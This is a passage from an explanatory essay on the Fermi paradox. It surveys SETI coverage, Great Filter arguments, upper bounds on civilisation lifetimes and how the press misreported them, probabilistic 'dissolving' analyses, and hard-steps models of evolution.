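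So people can restrain a technology that is profitable and cheap, as long as it has a good substitute and breaches are visible. But the ozone layer can also withstand some cheating. If 1 per cent of producers break the rules, it recovers a little later. Among a million people able to engineer a lethal virus, the same rate of cheating would mean 10,000 violators, and one of them might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

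Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century. The World Health Organization led a campaign against it, which the United States and the Soviet Union both supported during the Cold War, and declared the disease eradicated in 1980. The campaign had great advantages. Smallpox infects only humans, its rash is easy to recognise, the vaccine was cheap and lasted for years, and nobody made money from the disease. Health workers could therefore find each outbreak and vaccinate the people around it until the virus stopped spreading.

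Restraint over the smallpox virus itself has been much less complete. The Soviet Union secretly produced it as a weapon even after eradication. Today two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, hold the only authorised stocks, but scientists have published the virus's genetic sequence, and no campaign can remove it from every computer that has a copy. A Canadian team built horsepox, a related virus, from DNA fragments ordered by mail for about $100,000, and its work became public in 2017. People can also copy AI software, so a pause in AI development would not remove existing copies.

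## What searches of the sky have found, and what limit they put on lifetimes

Astronomers have searched for other technological species for more than sixty years and have not confirmed a single signal, structure or artefact. This is weak evidence that civilisations are short-lived, because the searches for signals have covered so little that many civilisations could exist without our having noticed. We can be more confident that no civilisation has spread across the whole Galaxy, but self-destruction is only one possible reason for that.

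### Radio and laser surveys

Astronomers have mostly listened for radio signals. Corbet (2025), in *A Less Terrifying Universe?*, reviews the best-known projects, including META, which surveyed the northern sky, and Breakthrough Listen, which uses large telescopes at Green Bank in West Virginia and Parkes in Australia. Several projects have produced candidate signals, but nobody has detected any of them again. The most famous is the "Wow!" signal, which the Big Ear telescope in Ohio picked up in 1977. One recent proposal is that it came from a cloud of hydrogen that brightened suddenly because of a flare from a very magnetic dead star. Another candidate seemed to come from Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, but turned out to be interference from Earth.

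A signal that has not repeated could still be real, since a transmitter may send only now and then. Astronomers can confirm such a signal only by watching the same spot for a long time.

Researchers also point radio telescopes at planets that look promising for other reasons, such as K2-18b, where some astronomers believe they have found a gas that on Earth comes mostly from marine life. *The Search for Technosignatures* (Vidal, Fields and colleagues, 2026) reports that a search from two sites for signals from the planet found no good candidates.

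Other surveys look for very short flashes of a single colour, which could come from lasers. A laser beam can be narrow and powerful enough to briefly outshine the star behind it. Astronomers have not confirmed any laser signals either.

### How much of the radio search is done

In *How Much SETI Has Been Done?*, Wright, Kanodia and Lubar (2018) measured how much of the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) radio astronomers had covered. They first defined a complete search as one that would find every transmitter within about 33,000 light years that appeared at least as strong as the planetary radar at Arecibo in Puerto Rico. Astronomers would have to search the whole sky at every frequency from 10 megahertz to 115 gigahertz, allow for signals of different bandwidths and polarisations, and watch long enough to catch a signal that came only once a year.

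These requirements define a space with eight dimensions, and the major surveys had covered about six parts in a billion billion of it. If the whole space were the Earth's oceans, the part searched would be about 8,000 litres, between a large hot tub and a small swimming pool. Smithsonian Magazine repeated Wright's remark to a reporter that you wouldn't always expect to find a fish in a random hot tub's worth of seawater.

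The exact figure depends on how one defines the search space. With the definition above, halving the distance limit would roughly quadruple the share covered. *The radio search for technosignatures in the decade 2020-2030* (2019) cites a 2010 estimate by Jill Tarter and colleagues that put the searched part of the ocean at between 0.07 millilitres and 2,100 litres, depending on whether a transmitter lasts for 100 years or 3 billion. In every version of the estimate, nearly all of the ocean remains unsearched.

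A survey that detects nothing may rule out very little. Breakthrough Listen observed 692 nearby stars between 1.1 and 1.9 gigahertz and would have detected a continuous beam half as strong as Arecibo's if it was pointing at us at the time. But a one-megawatt transmitter broadcasting in all directions is much fainter. Wright and colleagues calculate that the survey shows only that such transmitters are at least about 0.9 light years apart. The nearest star is more than four light years away, so every star could have one beside it.

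Astronomers have searched more since 2018. *A SETI Search of 10 Million Star Systems* (Centauri Dreams, 2020) describes a survey of the constellation Vela with the Murchison Widefield Array, a radio telescope in Western Australia. According to the title of its paper, the survey expanded the search space by "orders of magnitude". Even a thousandfold increase would only raise the 8,000 litres to 8 million, or about three Olympic swimming pools.

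### Waste heat and giant structures

A civilisation that collects starlight would give off waste heat as infrared light, so astronomers can look for it even if it sends no signals. The Ĝ ("G-hat") survey looked for this heat in about 100,000 galaxies and found none in which a civilisation was using more than 85 per cent of the starlight.

Ćirković thought this result greatly limited what very advanced civilisations could be like. Wright and colleagues disagree, and they seem right, because 85 per cent is close to the most that any technology could use. A civilisation that had enclosed half the stars in its galaxy would still be within the limit.

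Searches of individual stars look for Dyson spheres, which are shells or swarms of collectors that capture most of a star's light. Corbet cites two searches from 2024 for stars that give off more infrared light than expected, which found seven and 54 candidates. The astronomer Andrew Blain soon questioned these candidates and doubted that such objects would be detectable at all. An earlier candidate, Tabby's Star, dims deeply and irregularly, as it might if a partly built Dyson sphere were passing in front of it. But several natural causes could explain the dimming, and radio and optical searches detected no signal.

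### Artefacts in the Solar System

We can receive a signal only if its sender was transmitting at the right time. Crawford estimates that if one civilisation appears each year and lasts for 1,000 years, the nearest one alive now would probably be several thousand light years away, too far for present surveys to detect. But any of the ten billion civilisations that would have existed by now could have sent a probe that is still in the Solar System. A search of the Solar System could therefore find evidence from any time in the past 4.5 billion years.

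Few people have looked for alien artefacts in the Solar System, even on the surfaces of the Moon and Mars. The Earth is a poor place to search for very old objects, because erosion and the movement of the continents destroy them. Vidal and colleagues cite an estimate that we would be unlikely to find artefacts here more than 4 million years old, which leaves out 99.9 per cent of the planet's history. The astronomer Avi Loeb has suggested that 'Oumuamua, an object that passed through the Solar System in 2017, might be artificial, but other astronomers dispute this.

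Crawford also proposes searching the Moon for something much smaller, dust from asteroid mining by other civilisations. Such mining would produce a great deal of debris, and the light of the civilisation's star would push the finest specks into interstellar space. Some might have landed on the Moon, where we could recognise a micron-sized grain of unusual alloy. This search could find traces of civilisations that had never sent anything towards us.

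### Why an unsettled Galaxy tells us more than a quiet one

If 1,000 civilisations were transmitting today, we might easily have missed all of them. It would be much harder to miss one that had settled the entire Galaxy and taken over the Earth. Settlers or self-copying machines can also stay long after a signal would have passed us, so a single civilisation that began at any time in the past few billion years would be enough to leave something for us to find.

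There has been plenty of time for a ship to cross the Galaxy. The Galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so a ship moving at a tenth of the speed of light would cross it in a million years. Vidal and colleagues point out that such a ship could have made the crossing 4,500 times since the Earth formed. Stopping to build new ships would take longer, but they cite estimates of 50 million to a billion years for exploring the Galaxy's whole disc.

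*A probabilistic analysis of the Fermi paradox* (Prantzos, 2020) models each civilisation as expanding at a steady speed for as long as it lasts. The volume it reaches grows with the cube of its lifetime, and the number of civilisations that exist at once grows in proportion to lifetime. Doubling the lifetime therefore multiplies the total volume they reach by sixteen, until the regions they occupy overlap or outgrow the thickness of the Galaxy's disc. Doubling the rate at which civilisations appear only doubles the total volume.

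*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) extends the argument to other galaxies. In its model, every galaxy has the same small chance per billion years of launching something that spreads by itself, such as self-copying probes. It spreads in a growing sphere, and no new observers can evolve in the galaxies it reaches. If launches could begin 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang and the spheres grew at a tenth of the speed of light, launches from one galaxy in a million would have filled half the Universe by now. Close to the speed of light, one in a billion would be enough. The untouched part shrinks exponentially as launches become more common, so ten times as many launches would fill 99.9 per cent instead of half.

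This limit applies only to aggressive expansion, in which a civilisation takes over everything it reaches, and not to civilisations that send a few probes and leave other planets alone. Wright and colleagues add that even a species that can travel everywhere may leave most places looking untouched. People can cross the Earth in days, yet most spots on its surface show no obvious sign of them. Alien machines could be in the Solar System now, and we would probably not know.

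Settlement could also stall if many colonies never founded others. Large regions would then stay empty, and we might live in one of them. Kipping replies that this is less likely for machines, which do not need a habitable planet at each stop.

A selection effect weakens the argument further. We could not have evolved on a planet that machines had already taken over, so observers would find themselves in an untouched region however much of the Universe machines occupied. Kipping accepts that our existence may therefore tell us little about how much of it they occupy. But this effect does not explain why we see no obvious sign of settlers on Mars or around the nearest stars, which they could have occupied without preventing our evolution.

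### A limit of 5,000 years

Some physicists have tried to turn the absence of aliens into a limit on how long civilisations last. Rahvar and Rouhani (2026), in *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, use a short form of the Drake equation:

$$N = N_{EH} \times f \times \frac{L}{L_s}$$

Here *N<sub>EH</sub>* is the number of Earth-like habitable planets in the Galaxy, *f* is the fraction of them that ever produce a technological civilisation, and *L<sub>s</sub>* is how long such a planet can support life. Each planet produces at most one civilisation. A civilisation that lasts *L* years out of a possible *L<sub>s</sub>* has a chance of *L*/*L<sub>s</sub>* of existing at any given moment.

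They take a million habitable planets and a window of 5 billion years, and assume that technology arises on every planet, so *f* is 1. Then

$$N = 10^6 \times 1 \times \frac{L}{5 \times 10^9} = \frac{L}{5{,}000}$$

If we are the only civilisation in the Galaxy now, *N* should be no more than about 1, so *L* should be no more than about 5,000 years.

This result depends largely on the assumed value of *f*. If technology arises on only one planet in a thousand, 1,000 planets produce it, and *L* can be as high as 5 million years. The number of planets is also uncertain, and Rahvar and Rouhani consider anything from 100,000 to 10 million plausible. The table shows the longest average lifetime that keeps *N* at or below 1.

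| Planets that produce technology | 100,000 habitable planets | 1 million | 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 50,000 years | 5,000 years | 500 years |
| One in a thousand | 50 million years | 5 million years | 500,000 years |
| One in a million | No limit | 5 billion years (the whole window) | 500 million years |

Nobody knows which row is right. If the first is, civilisations survive for an average of 5,000 years, and at most one in 200 can survive for a million. The last row is compatible with civilisations that almost never die out.

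The other weak premise is that *N* is no more than 1, which no search has shown. Rahvar and Rouhani argue that because signals take up to 100,000 years to cross the Galaxy, our telescopes give us a complete census of the past 100,000 years. This is wrong because we see each place at only one moment in its past. If a civilisation 1,000 light years away transmitted for 5,000 years and stopped 40,000 years ago, its last signals passed the Earth 39,000 years ago, and no telescope can pick them up now. Even for signals that are arriving today, searches have covered only a tiny fraction of the possibilities, comparable to a hot tub of water out of the ocean.

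Elsewhere in the paper they write, more cautiously, that civilisations lasting between 5,000 and 100,000 years could exist at the same time and never detect one another. They estimate that a civilisation travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would need about 300,000/√*N* years to reach another. Combined with *N* = *L*/5,000, this means civilisations would have to last about 77,000 years, with about 15 in the Galaxy at once, before they could expect to meet. On the paper's assumptions, that is a better estimate of the lifetime at which the lack of contact would become surprising.

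### How an upper limit became an average

Rahvar and Rouhani say repeatedly that their figure is an upper bound based on optimistic assumptions, not a prediction of how long civilisations last. Real lifetimes could be far shorter, or longer if *f* is small.

Press reports left out much of this. Gizmodo's *Astronomers Estimated the Lifespan of Alien Civilizations* first correctly reported the estimate as "no longer than roughly 5,000 years", but later said that civilisations last for around 5,000 years. News Maven's *If the universe is silent, it may be because civilizations die* treated this figure as the average, and subtracted the 300 years of our technological history to conclude that we might have about 4,700 left. A podcast guest in IBTimes UK's *The UFO 'Great Filter' Theory Sparks Fears* also speaks of an average lifetime of about 5,000 years, probably referring to the same paper.

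Universe Today did better because it quoted the warning that these are upper bounds. But it wrote that civilisations cannot on average last much longer than 5,000 years if we are to explain the silence, without adding that this requires technology to arise on every habitable planet. Garrett's estimate of 100 to 200 years differs because he proposes a cause for civilisations' end and does not infer their lifetime from silence alone.

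### Silence without destruction

Civilisations may be rare, a possibility that Sandberg, Drexler and Ord take seriously in their probability analysis. Prantzos gives an example in which one civilisation appears in the Galaxy every 10 million years and lasts for 2 million. The Galaxy then has a civilisation only a fifth of the time, so *N* is 0.2. Each civilisation would find the Galaxy otherwise empty and might conclude that the others had died young, even though they had all lasted 10,000 times as long as we have had industry.

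Other civilisations may also be hiding from us. In the "zoo hypothesis", they know about the Earth and deliberately leave it alone. Crawford considers this the only plausible explanation for why we would see no sign of other civilisations if there were many, but he doubts it because they would all have to obey the same rule. He therefore suspects that civilisations are rare, probably because some step in the evolution of life or technology is very unlikely. Ivliev suggests that machines might also spread without hiding and still be too small for us to notice.

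Slow growth is another possibility. In 2009 Jacob Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum questioned the assumption that a successful civilisation keeps growing exponentially. They argued that rapid growth may be unsustainable across a galaxy, as it is on a planet, so the civilisations that last may be those that expand slowly or not at all. If the number of settled star systems doubled every 1,000 years, 37 doublings would cover the Galaxy's 100 billion stars, and the speed of the ships would be the main limit. If a civilisation instead added one system every 1,000 years, it would need 100 trillion years. Under their proposal, civilisations that grew too fast might still collapse, but slow ones could survive indefinitely without our seeing them.

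Corbet proposes that technology levels off. He imagines about 100,000 civilisations in the Galaxy, somewhat more advanced than ours, that cannot build Dyson spheres or have no use for so much energy. They do not run powerful beacons for millions of years, because the cost is high and the benefit small. They may send out probes that copy themselves, but they stop exploring after meeting perhaps 100 other civilisations much like their own, partly from boredom and partly from fear that the probes will turn on them. Probes travelling at a thousandth of the speed of light would meet that many in about 2 million years, leaving 99.9 per cent of the Galaxy unexplored.

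Corbet's evidence for a plateau is thin. He cites signs that patents and scientific papers are becoming less disruptive, that computer chips are improving more slowly, and that energy use per person in the United States has fallen since 1979. These trends cover a few decades in the history of one species. He also thinks that technology only slightly better than ours could reach the nearest stars, so a plateau would not prevent settlement. His explanation therefore depends on every civilisation losing interest or becoming afraid, because a single one that persisted could fill the Galaxy. He admits that this may be the explanation's weakest point.

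It explains the lack of signals much better. On Rahvar and Rouhani's most optimistic assumptions, if 100,000 civilisations existed at once, their average lifetime would be 500 million years, but the radio surveys don't rule out that many. They would be about 470 light years apart. The Square Kilometre Array, a group of radio telescopes now under construction, might detect stray transmissions like the Earth's from up to about 650 light years away, so astronomers may be able to test the idea within a few decades.

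## Whether the silence points to a danger ahead of us or a barrier behind us

If no civilisation has settled the Galaxy, either civilisations like ours hardly ever arise or something almost always stops them afterwards. The first possibility is no threat to us, but the second means that something will probably stop us too. People have tried to work out which is true by reasoning about probabilities and by looking for improbable events in the history of life.

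### Hanson's trade-off

The nine steps of Hanson's Great Filter are:

1. The right star system
2. Something that reproduces itself, such as RNA, a molecule related to DNA
3. Simple single-celled life
4. Complex single-celled life
5. Sexual reproduction
6. Many-celled life
7. Tool-using animals with big brains
8. Where we are now
9. An explosion of colonisation

His argument rests on the observation that nobody seems to have completed the ninth step anywhere we can see. He expected a civilisation that did so to spread at close to the speed of light and rebuild star systems in ways we would notice. Our part of the Universe contains about a billion trillion stars, and all of them look natural.

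Hanson thought that, on ordinary assumptions, our descendants have more than a one in a thousand chance of starting such an explosion within a million years. Suppose a million civilisations have reached our stage, and each had a one in a thousand chance of spreading. About 1,000 should have spread, but we see none. Either far fewer than a million got this far, or the chance of going further is much smaller than one in a thousand.

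Biologists have plausible accounts of the early steps that don't make any of them wildly improbable, and technological optimists have a plausible account of how people might reach the stars. Given the silence, they cannot all be right. If it was easy to get this far, it must be harder to go on. Hanson therefore thought that evidence of extraterrestrials would probably be bad news. A radio signal from a civilisation at our stage would suggest that the first eight steps are fairly easy, and the news would be worse if the sender were nearby.

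Hanson suspected that the improbable steps are mostly biological, because we understand those least. He calculated that eleven steps would be enough to explain the silence if the chance of passing each averaged one in a hundred. All eleven would succeed about once in 10<sup>22</sup> attempts, and there are only about 10<sup>21</sup> stars. But one of his eleven steps is humanity avoiding self-destruction in the near future. If every step is equally hard, our chance of doing so is 1 per cent, even though most of the filter is biological. He spread the difficulty evenly only as an illustration, and his argument cannot show how much of it belongs to the last step.

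The barrier ahead might also be harmless. If travel between the stars is practically impossible, even for machines, we could survive at home for as long as the Sun can support life and never spread. The silence suggests self-destruction only if civilisations that lasted could expand and would do so visibly.

### How reliable the destruction would have to be

Suppose again that a million civilisations reach our stage and 99 per cent of them destroy themselves. That leaves 10,000, any one of which might settle the Galaxy. The failure rate would have to be above 99.9999 per cent for fewer than one to survive on average.

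Few dangers are reliable enough to explain the silence. Bostrom (2008), in *Where Are They?*, rules out asteroids and supervolcanoes because some civilisations would be lucky enough to escape them. He also rules out collapses from which people recover. A species that collapsed a thousand times and lost a thousand years each time would be delayed by only a million years, and some planets are billions of years older than the Earth. He thinks the most likely candidate is a technology that virtually every advanced civilisation discovers and that almost always destroys those who discover it.

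Hanson made a similar complaint about astronomers who explained the silence by psychology. Carl Sagan and William Newman, for example, had claimed that civilisations either destroy themselves with nuclear weapons or lose their aggression so completely that they never expand. Hanson replied that they gave no reason to expect this to happen reliably enough to explain the silence. When imperial China closed itself to exploration for a time, European countries explored instead.

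The silence can support only the extreme view that practically every civilisation destroys itself, so it is poor evidence about more ordinary levels of risk. Out of a million civilisations, 900,000 would remain if 10 per cent destroyed themselves, and 100,000 if 90 per cent did. Either number would be more than enough to fill the Galaxy, so an empty Galaxy cannot help us decide whether our own risk is 10 per cent or 90.

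### Why silence cannot choose between the two explanations

We can start by giving equal credence to three hypotheses: that life is rare, that civilisations are common but die early, and that civilisations are common and lasting. We would expect silence under either of the first two. Under the third we would expect to see somebody, so the silence rules it out, and the other two each rise from a third to a half. This gives us more reason to fear that civilisations die early, but it equally gives us more reason to think that life is rare, so the silence doesn't help us choose between them.

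The answer therefore depends on what one believed beforehand. Someone who started with 60 per cent on rare life, 10 per cent on early death and 30 per cent on lasting civilisations ends with 86 per cent on rare life and 14 per cent on early death. Someone who started with the first two figures reversed ends with 86 per cent on early death. They still disagree by the same factor of six after seeing the same sky. A fourth hypothesis, that civilisations are common and lasting but hard to see, would also be consistent with the silence.

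These calculations do not treat our own existence as evidence. Under the self-indication assumption, which favours hypotheses with more observers, our existence would count against life being rare. Even if life is rare, we might not be safe, because, as Bostrom points out, intelligence might be extremely unlikely both to evolve and to last.

### Life on Mars

To choose between the explanations, we need evidence that is more likely under one than the other. Bostrom argued that life on Mars would be such evidence, and he hoped space probes would find none. If life began independently on two planets around one star, it has presumably begun on millions of planets across the Galaxy. The origin of life could then hardly be the improbable step, and self-destruction would become a more likely explanation.

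We cannot judge how easily life begins from its existence on Earth, since observers always find themselves on an inhabited planet. But we could have existed whether or not anything had ever lived on Mars, so Mars is a fairer test.

Bostrom thought that finding life on Mars would be worse news the more complex the life was. Suppose the hypothesis that life is rare is split in two, with a quarter of our credence on a very improbable origin of life and a quarter on some improbable later step, such as complex cells, while early death keeps the remaining half. Finding microbes that arose independently on Mars would practically eliminate the first quarter. If the other hypotheses predict such microbes equally well, the credence in early death would rise to two-thirds. A vertebrate fossil would also rule out most of the later steps as the improbable one, leaving early death as the main explanation.

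A sterile Mars would be much weaker evidence than the discovery of life there. If independent life had only a 10 per cent chance of appearing on Mars even when life begins easily, finding none would lower the probability of early death from 50 per cent to about 49. A sterile Mars would therefore be only very slightly good news, in Bostrom's terms, although finding life there could raise the probability of early death a lot.

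The life would also need to have arisen independently of ours. Meteorites can carry rock from one planet to another and might carry microbes too. Hanson noted that if life on Mars and Earth shared a common ancestor, we would know little more than before about how easily life begins.

### Guesses treated as measurements

*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) questions whether the silence needs much explaining. It argues that the paradox arises because people multiply single guesses for the terms of the Drake equation as though each were certain.

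They show the effect with a toy model. Nine factors multiply together to give the chance that a star has a civilisation. We know only that each factor lies between 0 and 0.2, with every value equally likely. If we use the middle value of 0.1 for all nine, the chance per star is one in a billion, and a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have 100 civilisations. The chance of finding none is then about 4 in 10<sup>44</sup>. If we instead draw each factor at random from its range, and repeat this many times, the galaxy is empty 21 per cent of the time.

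The average is still 100 because a few of the draws give thousands of civilisations, even though half give fewer than about nine. Similarly, someone who thinks a galaxy is equally likely to hold 200 civilisations or none expects 100 on average, but should not be surprised to find it empty.

Sandberg and colleagues then applied this reasoning to the real equation in two ways. They first collected dozens of published estimates of *N*, which ranged from 0.0003 to 100 million, and randomly recombined their values for the separate factors. The average *N* was 53 million, but 30 per cent of the combinations gave an *N* below 1. They treated this share as the probability that we are alone in the Galaxy.

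For the second calculation they chose the ranges themselves:

| Factor | Assumed range |
|---|---|
| Stars formed per year, *R\** | 1 to 100 |
| Fraction of stars with planets, *f<sub>p</sub>* | 0.1 to 1 |
| Suitable planets per system, *n<sub>e</sub>* | 0.1 to 1 |
| Fraction where life begins, *f<sub>l</sub>* | Practically zero to 1, with an even chance of being above 0.63 |
| Fraction where intelligence evolves, *f<sub>i</sub>* | 0.001 to 1 |
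| Fraction that are detectable, *f<sub>c</sub>* | 0.01 to 1 |
| Detectable lifetime, *L* | 100 to 10 billion years |

For every factor except *f<sub>l</sub>*, they spread the probability evenly over powers of ten, so *L* is as likely to lie between 100 and 1,000 years as between a billion and 10 billion. For the origin of life they used

$$f_l = 1 - e^{-\lambda V t}$$

where *λ* is the rate at which life begins in a given volume of suitable chemicals, *V* is that volume and *t* is the time available. The product *λVt* is the average number of times life would begin on a planet. They set its median at 1, which they considered generous, but gave it a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude, an order of magnitude being a factor of ten.

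They chose such a large spread because nobody knows how life began. The right chemicals might have filled oceans or only thin films on hot rock, and that difference alone changes *V* by a factor of 10<sup>20</sup> or more. The rate *λ* is even less certain. Suppose life needed one particular chain of units, with four kinds of unit joining at random. A modest change in the assumed length of the chain would then greatly change the estimate of how common life is. A random chain of 40 units would be the right one about once in 10<sup>24</sup> attempts, and a random chain of 140 units about once in 10<sup>84</sup>.

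With these inputs, the average *N* is 27 million and the median is 0.32. We have a 52 per cent chance of being alone in the Galaxy and a 38 per cent chance of being alone in the observable Universe. These are the probabilities before we take the silence into account, so the silence should not surprise us much.

### What the silence does to each factor

Sandberg and colleagues next asked how different kinds of silence should change these probabilities.

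| Evidence taken into account | Chance we are alone in the Galaxy | Chance we are alone in the observable Universe | Median *f<sub>l</sub>* | Median *L* (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% | 0.64 | 1 million |
| No civilisation at 1,000 sampled stars | 53% | 39% | 0.09 | 860,000 |
| None within about 60 light years | 57% | 42% | 0.000003 | 450,000 |
| No galaxy-wide civilisation in 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% | 4 × 10<sup>−19</sup> | 900,000 |
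| Nobody has ever settled our region | 99.6% | 85% | 3 × 10<sup>−38</sup> | 1 million |

The median for the origin of life falls by a factor of between 7 and about 10<sup>37</sup>, while the median for *L* never falls by much more than a factor of two. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the improbable step is more likely to be behind us than ahead, and that pessimism about human survival based on the Fermi paradox is unfounded.

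A rough calculation shows why the silence affects the two factors so differently. If all the factors except *f<sub>l</sub>* and *L* take their median values and life begins on every suitable planet, one civilisation appears about every 300 years. If each lasts a million years, the Galaxy has about 3,000 of them. That number would fall below one if civilisations lasted less than about 300 years, which has a 6 per cent chance under the assumed range for *L*, or if life began on fewer than one planet in 3,000, which has a 47 per cent chance under the range for *f<sub>l</sub>*. The silence therefore counts mostly against an easy origin of life, because we already thought it quite possible that life is that rare.

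We may still be in danger. The assumed range gives a one in eight chance that civilisations last less than 1,000 years on average. The silence barely changes that probability, so it gives us little reason to worry more.

The last row of the table is weaker evidence about *L* than it looks. The formula behind it, at least in the main text, uses *N*/*L*, the rate at which civilisations appear. *L* cancels out, so its median would stay at a million years whatever we observed. In effect, the calculation assumes that civilisations can settle the Galaxy however briefly they last, so we cannot use it to judge whether they destroy themselves first. The 99.6 per cent also assumes that we would recognise settlers if they were here. If we might not, the true figure lies between the original 52 per cent and 99.6 per cent.

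### When the pessimists would be right

Sandberg and colleagues say their conclusion would fail, and the silence could point to a barrier ahead, if scientists narrowed the uncertainty about past steps to less than seven orders of magnitude or if *f<sub>c</sub>* turned out to be radically uncertain.

Suppose biologists established that life begins on at least one suitable planet in a hundred. With the other inputs unchanged, there would still be about a 20 per cent chance that *N* is below 1. But if we then learned that *N* is below 1, the chance that civilisations last less than 1,000 years on average would rise from one in eight to nearly half. With the original, very broad range for the origin of life, the same discovery would raise it only to about 18 per cent. The reassurance depends on our ignorance of how life began, so a discovery such as independent life on Mars could greatly weaken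 that reassurance.

Critics object that the main result depends mainly on the uncertainty about *f<sub>l</sub>*, and that the distribution chosen for it is unusual and poorly justified. Multiplying many uncertain fractions, most of which cannot exceed 1, also pushes the answer towards an empty Galaxy. The paradox returns under assumptions that these critics find more plausible. Defenders reply that nobody has shown how a self-copying molecule could arise easily, so nobody knows enough to rule out very low values.

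The critics are right that the result depends mainly on the range for *f<sub>l</sub>*. Sandberg and colleagues themselves report that, even with every other factor at its most optimistic published value, this range alone gives a 41 per cent chance that we are alone in the Galaxy. But the defenders are more convincing when they argue that very low values are possible. One can doubt that the standard deviation should be 50 orders of magnitude and still think it should be more than seven.

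Other ways of representing ignorance can imply that civilisations are even rarer. The physicist Max Tegmark treated every order of magnitude of the distance between civilisations as equally likely. Only six of them lie between the size of our Galaxy and that of the observable Universe, and there is no limit to how many lie beyond, so he concluded that our nearest neighbours are probably outside the observable Universe. Lacki (2016), in *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences*, proposed a compromise for weighting the chance that intelligence evolves at a suitable site. It gives the range from one in ten to one in 10<sup>10</sup> roughly the same weight as the range from one in 10<sup>10</sup> to one in 10<sup>100</sup>. This leaves more room for evidence to change our minds, but the range he considered extends so far down that most of the weight still falls on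 extremely small chances.

### Picking locks against the clock

The fossil record might show whether our past contained improbable steps. The physicist Brandon Carter began this line of argument in 1983, when he noticed that intelligence took about 5 billion years to appear on Earth and that the Sun will last for about 10 billion. He saw no reason why the time evolution takes should be related to the lifetime of a star. If intelligence usually took far less than 10 billion years, we would expect to find ourselves on a much younger Earth. But if it usually took far longer, it would not appear on most planets before their stars died, and on the few where it did appear by luck, it would tend to appear late in the star's life. Carter preferred this explanation, which implies that creatures like us are very rare.

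In Carter's model, a "hard step" is one that would usually take longer than the time available. Hanson explained the consequences with an example in which you have one hour to pick five locks in order by trying combinations at random. The locks have one, two, three, four and five dials, so each takes ten times as long as the one before. You will succeed about once in 10,000 attempts. Hanson calculated how long each lock takes on average in those successes.

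| Lock | Usual time | Average time when all five open within the hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 dial | 36 seconds | 35 seconds |
| 2 dials | 6 minutes | 4.5 minutes |
| 3 dials | 1 hour | 12 minutes |
| 4 dials | 10 hours | 14 minutes |
| 5 dials | 100 hours | 14 minutes |

About 14 minutes remain at the end. The last two locks take the same time although one is ten times harder, because anyone who needed longer would have run out of time. So we cannot tell how hard a step was from how long it took on Earth. But if our past contained several hard steps, they should be spaced fairly evenly, with a similar gap between the last one and the end of the Earth's habitable period.

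Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, gives the average timing. If a planet is habitable for a time *t<sub>h</sub>* and all *n* hard steps happen, step *m* comes on average at

$$\langle t_m \rangle = \frac{m}{n+1}\,t_h$$

Climate models suggest that the Earth will be habitable for about 5.7 billion years in all, much less than the Sun's full lifetime. Four hard steps would then come at about 1.1, 2.3, 3.4 and 4.6 billion years, and humans appeared at roughly the last of these times.

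Hanson estimated that there were seven to nine hard steps, about 0.3 billion years apart, and so predicted that the Earth would stay habitable for only about another 0.3 billion years. More recent estimates are nearer a billion years. His model gives only about a 4 per cent chance of so long a remaining period, which suggests that he counted too many steps.

### The case against hard steps

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) dispute the whole approach in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*. They examine the five most popular candidates for hard steps: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and humans. The main evidence that these were improbable is that each seems to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues suggest that some happened more than once, but that the other occurrences left no trace.

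An amoeba called *Paulinella* shows how this could happen. More than a billion years ago, the ancestor of plants and many algae took in a photosynthetic bacterium, which became a permanent part of its cells. Many biologists treated this as a unique event. But *Paulinella* did much the same independently about 100 million years ago, and only three photosynthetic *Paulinella* species are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would almost certainly never have known about them.

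A step can also be unique because the first to take it stopped others from following. Early life may have eaten or outcompeted any life that arose later, and the oxygen that living things released would have ruined the chemistry that produced life. Modern humans may have stopped the Neanderthals in a similar way.

Mills and colleagues explain our late arrival by an earlier lack of oxygen. People can live permanently only where oxygen is at least 53 to 59 per cent of today's level, and the air has reliably contained that much only for about the last 400 million years, or 9 per cent of the Earth's history. Fires in the open air need about 88 per cent of today's level. Carter could think of no reason why intelligence should have been delayed if it evolves easily, but the lack of oxygen is a good reason.

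Mills and colleagues do not prove that the steps were easy. They say that they have not falsified the hard-steps model, and they accept that few planets may have the right starting conditions for oxygen to build up. Their claim that the Great Filter depends on hard steps is less convincing, because if none of the past steps was improbable, Hanson's argument would place the whole filter ahead of us. Avoiding that conclusion requires denying that the silence needs explaining. They do point out that radio searches have covered very little, but that does not explain why the Galaxy is unsettled.

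Watson accepted part of the criticism and revised the model. Photosynthesis evolved perhaps 500 million years before oxygen built up in the air, and complex cells existed for more than a billion years before large animals. He therefore added waiting periods during which the next step could not happen. When these periods total 1.5 billion years, the best fit falls from four hard steps to between two and three. One of these is the appearance of humans, and he thinks the others were probably oxygen-releasing photosynthesis and complex cells.

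Astronomers may be able to test the two views by studying the air of planets around other stars. If there are no hard steps, Mills and colleagues expect oxygen-rich air to be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. Watson expects that we will almost certainly find no planet whose oxygen comes from life. Oxygen can build up without life, but oxygen together with methane would be hard to explain without it. On Hanson's reasoning, finding many planets with oxygen from life would be worse news than finding microbes on Mars, because it would show that at least two of the candidate steps are easy.

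How much worse depends on whether a later step was hard. Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, conjecture that the two hardest steps were the genetic code and human language. In both cases, a code is useless without an interpreter, which itself depends on the code, so the two have to develop together. Genes, for example, carry the instructions for building the molecules that read genes. If language was as hard as they suspect, the Galaxy could be full of planets with forests and animals, and the improbable step would still be behind us.

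## What our own existence is said to imply about the future

Some philosophers and physicists have tried to learn about our future from the fact that we exist and from our place in history. They use anthropic reasoning, which means drawing conclusions from evidence while allowing for the fact that somebody had to exist to collect it. In easy cases, we only need to ignore some of the evidence, such as the fact that our own planet has life. Cases are harder when different observers would see different things, because we then need a rule for how surprised to be at what we see. The two best-known rules have very different implications for human survival.

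### Two rules and a coin toss

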